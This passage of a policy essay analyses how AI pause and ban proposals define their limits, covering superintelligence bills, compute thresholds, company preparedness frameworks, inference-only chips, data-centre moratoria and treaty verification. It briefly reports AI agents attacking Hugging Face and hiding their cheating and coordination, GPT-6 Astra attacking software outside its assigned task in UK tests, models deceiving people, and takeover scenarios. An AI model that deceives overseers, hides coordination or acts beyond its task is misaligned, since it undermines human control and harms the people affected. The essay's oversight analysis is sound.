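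The phrase "domains or tasks" makes this problem worse, since a model could lead in most tasks but few domains. A program can generate and score any number of tasks in mathematics and programming, but writing a thousand separate tests of running a hospital is hard. A treaty or law would need a fixed, weighted list of domains or tasks, which would then have the same problems as benchmark limits.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

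AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* reproduces a US bill that covers models that exhibit, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order used almost the same words and applied them even to models with safeguards against misuse.

The phrase serves a sound purpose. Without it, a developer could train a model to refuse dangerous requests and claim that the model lacks the ability, even though a few hours of fine-tuning would restore it. A company could also sell a model just below the threshold and let customers add the missing capability.

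The word "easily" is hard to apply. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, which is easy for anyone who knows which settings to change, but finding them was a research problem. A literal reading of "easily" could therefore make a model illegal long after its developer had finished it.

A drafter could limit the phrase to changes that a competent team can make with known methods, within a month, using less than 1% of the original training compute. Inspectors could try such changes on a finished model. The definition in the sponsors' September 23 release omits the phrase, but a ban without similar wording would be much easier to evade.

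### The power to disempower humanity

The second definition is closer to what Sanders and Casar fear, but it is harder to test because nobody can let a system try to overthrow a government to find out whether it could. The answer also depends on how many copies are running, what money and machines they control, and who is watching them. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer but dangerous if it controlled a company's servers. A regulator would have to specify these circumstances before judging the capability.

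The early summary mentioned "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", but the later release refers only to overthrowing it. "Undermining" could have covered a model that writes effective propaganda.

Sanders and Casar also list "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are closer to what an inspector could observe. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these characteristics, whereas Stan describes the last as a warning sign. The difference is large because a ban on every model able to deceive would cover much of what is already in use. Current models deceive people at times. Axios reports, for example, that the OpenAI agents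 that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

Modifying its own functions can be read just as broadly. An agent can change how it behaves by editing the notes it works from or by rewriting its own training code, but only the second resembles recursive self-improvement, which Casar told reporters the bill targets. In the sponsors' release, he refers more narrowly to AI developing new AI "instead of humans". That would be a better legal test, though an inspector would still have to decide how much human involvement the law requires.

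### The number in the Act

The Act would first affect developers through an immediate pause on developing "advanced" AI, which Sanders and Casar propose alongside a permanent ban on superintelligence. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Like the MIRI draft, the bill therefore combines a rule, the compute threshold for ordinary cases, with a standard, the ban that would still apply to a superintelligence trained with fewer operations.

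This threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's. It would have allowed DeepSeek-V3, and would let a developer using 2026 methods train with three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 used. The pause would still cover most new frontier models. If "development" includes later training, the pause might also stop a company from correcting a fault in an old model above the threshold, such as GPT-4o.

The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. These conditions are easy to verify but are a poor measure of risk. A president could end the pause early by pushing through weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release.

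Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Supporters include people who build these systems. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

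None of these people was arguing about the definition. That may be reasonable for the supporters, since a bill with little chance of passing a Republican Congress is mainly a way to open a negotiation. The Future of Life Institute defended its 2023 letter in the same way, but this defence would no longer hold if the bill passed.

### Developers' thresholds for particular capabilities

AI companies have written narrower definitions for their own safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each of three risks. Models at the "High" level need safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level also need them during development.

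| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or removes other bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert make a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work itself with laboratory equipment |
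| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates the research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 pace for months |

These definitions are much easier to apply than "superintelligence", because each names a task and most name the person doing it. A tester can give novices a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles the dangerous one and compare the results of those who have the model with those who don't. But the definitions still contain vague words such as "meaningful" and "many". The research threshold has a worse problem, because nobody can tell that progress has run at five times its old pace for months until those months are over. OpenAI therefore added an earlier indicator, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists.

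Anthropic's 2025 policy set a more concrete research threshold, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. An employer could judge that fairly well, but a government inspector would find it harder because the standard depends on what one company expects of its junior staff.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks, the first model it had placed there. On 7 August, while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model would reach that level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls.

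For 25 days, then, OpenAI didn't know whether its own model was over the line. A legal ban would need a rule for such a period. Suppose p is the probability that a model is over the line, L is the cost of letting a dangerous model through, and C is the cost of stopping a harmless one. Going ahead has an expected cost of p × L, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Stopping is therefore better when:

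p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the regulator should stop training once the probability of danger reaches 1%, so a "cannot rule out" standard is appropriate. If the two harms are equal, the regulator should wait until danger is more likely than not, and a confirmed finding is the better standard. People who disagree about how bad the worst case is will therefore disagree about the standard of evidence, even when they agree on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

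Ruling out a capability takes many tests. If a model fails at an attack 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures, and a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times. The tests also measure only what the model does with the testers' tools and prompts.

A positive result needs fewer trials, but testers still have to show that it meets the definition. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked software that other systems depended on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. This is strong evidence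 that Astra was more dangerous than Sol, but weaker evidence about how it would perform against "well-defended real systems", because the attacks were simulated.

OpenAI's next steps matter as much for a moratorium. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published in September by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted OpenAI's 2025 promise to "halt further development" until safeguards were in place if its technology went beyond its ability to operate safely. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, which allowed development to continue with safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided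 both that the model was dangerous and that the safeguards were good enough.

### When the developer owns the rule

In 2023, Anthropic made its best-known commitment, which the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quotes as a promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced the company's safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. About six months later, Sanders's office said the bill would hold Anthropic to its 2023 promise, without mentioning that the company had withdrawn it.

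A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others don't, less careful companies will produce the same models a little later. A similar clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

But the new threshold is harder to apply than the one it replaced. Anthropic would have to know how far ahead it was, but its rivals' best models may be unreleased. A "significant" lead could mean three months or a year. The pause is least likely to apply when the race is closest, which is when developers have the strongest reasons to cut corners on safety.

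The episode shows that a definition is worth little when the party it binds can rewrite it. Casar makes this point about voluntary commitments in general, saying that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The pledge still had some use, because Anthropic had written down a threshold in advance and so had to change it in public, where outsiders noticed. Anthropic might still accept a pause that bound everyone, since its stated reason for the change would no longer apply if competitors had to stop too.

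### Stopping only if a condition is met

Several proposals combine a measurable trigger with a judgement about danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers above a compute threshold would come under strict oversight, with auditors examining the model, the developer's protection against theft and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

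Compute is only a filter here, as Heim and Koessler recommend, so a developer can still proceed with a model above the threshold if the audits go well. But "unacceptable" is a standard whose meaning the institutes would have to settle case by case. Institutes might also disagree about the same model, so the treaty would need a voting rule. A ban that any one institute could impose would be far stricter than one that required all of them to agree.

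In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued for conditional pauses through responsible scaling policies (RSPs), the kind of company policy that Anthropic later weakened. He argued that an ordinary pause lacks a clear condition for ending, while a good policy specifies both the capability that stops development and the evidence of safety that allows it to resume. He also thought developers would accept a future stop more readily than an immediate one. Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that companies and governments that disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

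That is an advantage in a negotiation but also a weakness, because people readily accept a conditional promise while they doubt that the condition will ever be met. When it is met, stopping means large losses, and the promise comes under the same pressure that ended Anthropic's. This is an argument for putting conditions in a law or treaty early, before anyone knows whose model will meet them first.

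Dario Amodei, who opposes a general moratorium, would let regulators block models above set capability thresholds. His proposal resembles the conditional treaty in that most development continues and danger is the reason to stop. But regulators would not be required to block these models, so a regulator that is short of staff, or under pressure from a president who wants to win a race, could choose not to act. If blocking were a duty, a developer or a rival could at least point to the breach.

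The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Supporters of development have to win over scientists and the public | The ban continues |
| Sanders and Casar, after the pause | The company has to get its plans and its release approved | The department can withhold approval |
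| Altman and Brockman's perplexity limits | The developer has to show sufficient safeguards | The developer stays below the limit |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | The institutes have to find the risks unacceptable | Development probably continues under oversight |
| Amodei | The regulator has to decide to block the model | The model goes ahead unless the regulator acts |

Suppose a regulator tests 20 models and finds that four are clearly dangerous, six are clearly safe and ten could be either. Under the same capability threshold, it would stop four models if it had to prove danger, but 14 if developers had to prove safety. Because current evaluations are imprecise, most models may fall in the uncertain group, and the burden of proof would then decide more cases than the definition of the threshold.

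A conditional rule can also help with the problem of judging a model before it exists, because a treaty could make the test results for one finished model decide whether the next, larger run may begin. Developers would know before starting a run whether it was allowed, and inspectors would have a finished model to test. The trigger would have to be set well below the dangerous level of capability, to leave room for the jump between one model and the next. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks on 5 February 2026, as a precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. A rule that forbade larger runs once a model reached High would have applied almost seven months earlier than one triggered at Critical, which would have applied only when Astra already existed.

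## Limiting chips, data centres or the use of new models instead

A government could try to stop frontier training without deciding how capable a model may become. It could restrict the chips or data centres that training needs, or restrict only the largest companies. It could also let developers train new models but make them wait before using those models for research. Every version proposed so far still needs a definition, though it is sometimes easier to write than a limit on capability.

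### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, co-author Krueger (2026) stresses that nobody could use the new chips to advance the frontier, even after stealing or smuggling them.

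The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make AI chips. Three of its authors point out in *Mint* that only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that ASML gets its mirrors from a single German supplier, Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and that one, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors. They think governments could halt production entirely if necessary. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, says new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold.

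### What makes a chip inference-only

Today's training chips also run models well, so a limit on chip speed would restrict both uses. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* divides inference, or running a model, into two phases. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast it can read from memory. Training also takes a lot of arithmetic, so a chip too slow to train a model would also be slow at processing long prompts. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) makes a similar criticism of American export controls, which limit a chip's total processing performance. Such limits don't help a government that wants people to keep running frontier models.

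Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author of the working paper, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict some operations that training requires. Training works backwards through the model and then changes its parameters, which inference doesn't do.

The most drastic design builds a model's parameters into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Toronto startup Taalas, which has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently encoded in its transistors. Taalas claims that the chip writes about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, though nobody had published an independent test. Cerebras's giant chip is also known for fast inference, but it can train models too, so a manufacturer calling its product an inference chip would not be enough to show that it can't train models.

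Llama 3.1 8B is small, with 8 billion parameters. At the same density, DeepSeek-V3 would need more than 80 chips like the HC1. The HC1 also has some memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that fine-tune a model without changing the original ones. A regulator would have to decide whether approval of a model covers its use with an adapter. If it does, somebody could add a dangerous skill to an approved model, but if it doesn't, owners may have to replace the hardware to correct a fault.

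A programmable chip that checks whether a model is on an approved list would be more flexible, but someone might defeat the check. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* cites a survey that found most enforcement mechanisms of this kind were policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

### Approved models and permitted training

The simplest way to define an approved model is to list every model that existed on a given date. Nobody would have to measure capability, and a chip maker could check whether a model is on the list. Holliday suggests approving models that have passed "some safety standards", which is more useful if somebody develops a safer model later. But then someone would again have to decide which tests a model must pass and who runs them.

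The proposal in Mint would also allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Somebody would have to limit the size of the training runs there, probably in FLOP.

The term "training-capable" also needs a numerical threshold. Holliday's test is whether a chip would be "practically useful" for training new models, but slow chips could be useful in large numbers. A million chips that each train at a hundredth of the normal speed would provide as much training compute as 10,000 ordinary chips, if their owner could connect them efficiently.

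Inference-only chips could also help somebody train a model elsewhere, because an approved model running on them can generate training data. In the earlier example of a model that writes 100 answers and trains on the best ten, writing the answers takes about 77% of the compute. An evader could do that part on legal chips and use far fewer hidden chips for the training. But the answers would come from an older model, so they would be less useful than answers from the model being trained.

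### How long the pause could last

The Mint article says a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. It acknowledges that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect, but its argument is about large-scale training. William Fithian, a statistician and another co-author, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. It would be hard to hide that many chips or pretend they were doing something else.

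An evader would need fewer chips as the pause went on, because training would become more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, repeating Astra's training run after ten years would take only about two chips, running for the same four to six months. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.2 each year, the run would still take about 16,000 chips. Training a model more capable than Astra would take more chips in either case, but a ten-year pause looks plausible only if efficiency gains slow sharply. The pause would slow them somewhat, since researchers need chips to test new training methods. The main uncertainty in the estimate is whether it would slow them enough.

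Missing even a small share of chips could shorten the pause. Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips, but that could still leave almost 10,000 unaccounted for in every 10 million. After about two years of threefold yearly gains, 10,000 chips could repeat Astra's run in four to six months. With sixteenfold yearly gains, they could do so after about ten months of progress.

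Replacing the old chips would take time, and in the meantime governments would have to make sure nobody used them for training. Fithian concedes that the tools for this are unfinished, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports no prototype that meets the standards its author considers necessary.

### China, cost and market power

The most obvious objection is that China would overtake the United States. The working paper avoids this objection by studying only a pause that both countries want, provided each can check that the other is complying. If China refused, the United States could still restrict China's supply of equipment, but Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on a pause with it.

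A short American pause might be possible without China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. If American companies stopped improving their models, their rivals would have less to copy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped improving its models. These estimates are a reasonable reply to someone who opposes any unilateral pause, but they don't support a ten-year pause.

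The authors answer the economic objection by arguing that people could keep using existing models, and that chips built for a single model could run them more cheaply. Few customers want such chips now, because a better model soon replaces the one they were built for. A pause would remove that problem. It would also protect companies with models on the approved list from new competitors, and the authors warn in Mint that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them.

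### Stopping new data centres

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026, would restrict buildings instead of chips. According to the bill's official summary, *Section by Section*, a facility counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it "for the development or operation of AI models at scale", or if it has a peak power load above 20 megawatts and either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling.

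Neither test applies only to frontier training. "Operation" covers a site used only to answer customers' questions, so the bill would stop companies from building the inference centres that the hardwired pause would allow. The second test doesn't mention AI, so a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasts would count if it drew 25 megawatts.

The summary doesn't define "at scale", which matters most for sites below 20 megawatts. At the earlier figure of about 10,000 H100s per 10 megawatts, a site just below 20 megawatts could hold nearly 20,000. These chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

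The bill would not limit what companies do at existing sites. A company could use the site where Astra was trained to train another model of the same size about every six months, with better methods each time. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training. The ban covers "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", so it is unclear whether the owner of an old site could install faster chips.

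The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that expressly ended it. That law would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth and keep electricity bills from rising. A company could prove that its models were safe and still be unable to build data centres. These conditions make sense for a bill about the wider effects of AI, but they do little to define when training more capable models would be acceptable.

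Krueger notes that 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres in November went against the industry, but he argues that a moratorium on new sites isn't enough. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, object that a ban would slow AI research and also prevent new computing power from helping the economy or solving social problems. Combined with a chip agreement, a halt to construction could still make existing chips easier to find and register, because fewer new ones would be going into service.

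### Criteria based on the company

Some laws use the developer's size to decide who has to comply. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Both laws first select developers using a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the financial tests only narrow that group.

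A company knows its revenue and spending before it starts a training run, and an auditor can check both. Better training methods don't loosen a test based on these figures, at least for revenue. Such a test suits a rule that companies must publish safety plans, because it spares small companies the paperwork.

It would be much less suitable for a prohibition. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything, and a government project may have no revenue. Spending is more closely tied to training, but at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company could finish a run above 10^26 before the rule applied to it. A large company could also fund a smaller one and buy the finished model, unless the law counted their accounts together.

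Without a compute threshold, a revenue test would also forbid much harmless work. A bank with $500 million in revenue, for example, could not train a small model to detect fraud. To allow this, lawmakers would have to specify which kinds of training to forbid, so they would again have to choose between a compute threshold and a capability threshold.

### Limiting the share of compute for research

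Another option is to limit the share of computing power that a company may use to improve its models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to devote all of their compute to inference for outside customers. Nobody would then have to distinguish dangerous research from harmless research, because both would stop, including safety research that needs compute.

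Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a softer version for the same group. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share of compute used for "capabilities R&D". The company in their example starts with 64% of its compute in this category. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

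The cap depends on what counts as capabilities research, and a company near its cap could again present ordinary improvements as safety work. The cap is also a percentage, so the permitted amount grows with the company. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 of them for capabilities research, which is more than Fithian's minimum estimate for training Astra.

### A waiting period for AI-assisted research

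A waiting period would allow training but restrict how the developer uses the resulting model. On 30 November, when Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in pretraining, he also said that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. For legislation, he suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

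The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes this as a spectrum from models that write data-filtering code to models that build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He wants a principled line between the two. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

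Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and even that gain depends on nothing else advancing in the meantime. He also criticises Amodei for being willing to adopt the longer wait only if competitors do the same.

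In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would have let them work twice as fast, each wait would delay them by only half its length. The table applies both assumptions to Häggström's six generations and includes a nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project uses as an example.

| Wait for each model | Delay over six generations if research stops | Delay if the old model works at half the speed |
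|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 84 days | 42 days |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for law) | 12 to 18 months | 6 to 9 months |
| Nine months (AI Futures Project's example) | 4.5 years | 2.25 years |

The trigger is harder to settle than the length. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that frontier AI has no single agreed definition, and that a definition based on capability makes the frontier a moving boundary. Anthropic's promise doesn't specify whose frontier a model has to advance. Suppose its best model scores 160 on a capability index, a rival's scores 165, and Anthropic trains one that scores 164. The new model advances Anthropic's own frontier but not the industry's. If the promise refers to the industry's frontier, Anthropic could use the model for research at once, even though it would speed up the company's work more than any model it had before. Anthropic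 also couldn't apply that reading if the rival's best model was still secret.

Amodei's proposed law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", which raises the question of how much greater. A company could release a series of small improvements, none significant by itself. Both versions also need a date on which training ends. The 14-day promise, read literally, does not stop Anthropic from using a checkpoint for research while still training the model.

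Fist and Khan raised a related problem before Amodei published the proposal. They called the idea of "pacing" AI research vague. They wanted governments to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, with thresholds based on rigorous analysis. They left open whether to choose those activities by their speed or by the kind of capability they improve.

A law could avoid the word "frontier" by forbidding developers to use any model younger than, say, 90 days for capabilities research. Inspectors would then check a model's age instead of its test scores. But developers often update their models, so the law would have to say when an updated model counts as new. If every update reset a model's age, a company that corrected a safety fault would have to wait another 90 days before using the corrected model for this research. If only large updates counted, the law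 would need a threshold for how much extra training makes a new model.

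## Checking compliance and punishing a breach

Every limit proposed so far, whether measured in operations, test scores, chips or days of waiting, requires someone to check whether developers comply and to act if they don't. A vague limit makes both jobs harder, and the problems begin long before any inspection.

A ban on training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" doesn't define what counts as more powerful. A cautious company will stay well away from anything that might count, while a bolder one will train the model and hire good lawyers to defend it, so the ban most restricts the developers who least needed it. Rivals can see that a competitor is still training but can't tell whether it is cheating or interprets the ban differently, and their suspicion gives them a reason to keep training too. An engineer who thinks her employer has crossed the line has nothing definite to report, and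 inspectors can describe the model they found but can't establish that it is a breach. A court deciding whether to send somebody to prison will be reluctant to supply the missing definition afterwards.

### Self-reporting

In April 2023, John Villasenor wrote for the Brookings Institution that a US government moratorium would be close to unenforceable. The government lacked the staff and technical means to check compliance itself, so he expected it to make companies and universities certify that they were doing no prohibited work. But there was no easy way to list the organisations that would have to certify, and he thought a breach would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. He contrasted the data and computing power used for AI, which are easy to get and have countless legal uses, with the uranium and centrifuges needed for nuclear weapons, which are hard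 to get and have few other uses.

His objection is even stronger under a vague threshold. In the United States, lying to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If a company certifies that it has done no training run above 10^24 FLOP, its own records can disprove the claim. But a prosecutor could hardly show that a company lied when it certified that it was training nothing "more powerful than GPT-4", because that is only an opinion.

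Scher and colleagues, by contrast, consider verification practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. This seems a good answer to Villasenor for large runs, since 100,000 AI chips are not "readily accessible" in any ordinary sense. He is still right about small runs, and more efficient training will gradually make those matter more. The missing list of developers is also less of a problem than it looked in 2023. Only 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so the list can't be very long.

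Self-reporting can also work if somebody else reports the same facts. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the enforcement of a compute limit to taxation, where employers withhold payroll tax before the worker gets paid and auditors look for underpayment later. The American tax agency estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of wages, which employers both report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. Chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers could fill the employer's role in a moratorium.

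Villasenor's remark about the government's lack of resources and authority describes the law of 2023, which Congress could change. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Bernie Sanders's data-centre bill would require the Energy Department to publish detailed quarterly reports on every AI data centre and let it inspect sites and subpoena records to verify the figures.

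### Registers, inspections and workload reports

MIRI's draft treaty relies much less on trust. Scher and colleagues think a voluntary system would fail because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors also have to know where a chip is before they can check what it does. Methods for checking chips remotely are immature, and an owner could defeat some of them by not updating the chip's built-in software.

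The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the most detailed procedure. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a site declared to the treaty's agency. They would give the agency a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections and any available serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice so the agency could watch. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction.

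A register shows where the chips are but not what they are doing, so the agency would also monitor the declared sites continuously. It could station inspectors there, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare which jobs the chips were running, and the agency could repeat some of them at its own facility. If an operator declared that a group of chips had spent the day answering customers' questions, but repeating that work took far less computing than declared, the agency wouldn't know what the chips had done for the rest of the day. Where the agency couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

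Inspectors have to account for nearly all the computing at large sites. Suppose they can explain 95% of it at a site with 100,000 chips, each achieving 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Over a year, the unexplained 5% is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for about sixty training runs at MIRI's limit. The draft would let the agency restrict the connections between chips, which would make it harder to combine scattered spare capacity into one training run.

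For undeclared sites, the draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. A majority of the treaty's fifteen-member council would have to approve each inspection, and the host government would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than twenty a year unless the council changed the number. Employees who reported a breach would be protected from retaliation and offered asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could prevent them from reporting it. A numerical limit also helps whistleblowers, because a technician can copy a job log as evidence of a breach but can't easily show that a model is close to superintelligence.

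Challenge inspections would be too slow for a declared site that broke the rules openly. The 100,000 chips in the example would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, while a government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues accept that detection doesn't stop a government willing to break the limit in public, so they rely on diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the project.

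Penalties in the website version go as far as cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, meant only as a last resort. A country could take such action on "credible evidence" that another was pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to. The draft's most severe penalty therefore depends on one of its vaguest phrases. The draft's presumption about unauthorised runs above the limit gives the accuser something measurable to prove, but it doesn't help with a run that hasn't started.

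### The evidence for each kind of limit

How much an inspector could prove differs greatly between a compute limit, a test-score limit and a ban on superintelligence.

| Limit | What the inspector needs to see | Who has it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Chip records, job logs, training code, saved copies of the model | The developer and the data centre's owner | Perhaps 30% with full records, a factor of two or more without |
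| Time horizon of eight hours | The model, the tasks, the best harness, a record of every attempt | The developer has the model, and the testers have the tasks | A factor of two each way, or far more if the model cheats |
| No superintelligence | The model, an agreed list of fields, and scores for the people it must not surpass | Nobody has the list or most of the scores | Nobody can estimate it |

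The larger the error in inspectors' estimates of compute, the wider the range around the limit in which a breach is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 10^24, and estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time and are equally likely to be too high or too low. An inspector who wants to be nearly certain of a breach then has to wait for an estimate of 2 × 10^24, while a developer who wants to be nearly certain of avoiding an accusation has to stop at 5 × 10^23. In that range, cautious developers give up training they were entitled to do, and reckless ones get away with breaches. An error of 30% would narrow the range to between about 7.7 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^24. Nobody knows where the range would begin or end for a ban on superintelligence.

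An honest developer near the limit can also look guilty. If it stops just short of 10^24 FLOP, about half of the estimates of its training compute will put it over. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear tests.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was unambiguous, but the two governments still spent much of the next sixteen years arguing about compliance.

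American scientists estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, using a formula of this kind:

Seismic magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

The value of a depends on the rock. It was well known for Nevada, where hot rock deep below the test site absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, in what is now Kazakhstan, lies on older and colder rock that carries the waves better, so the same explosion registers a higher magnitude there. If b is about 0.8, ignoring a 0.3 difference in magnitude overstates the yield by a factor of 2.4, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of more than 350.

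In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists disagreed. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in 1988 that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit, given the uncertainty.

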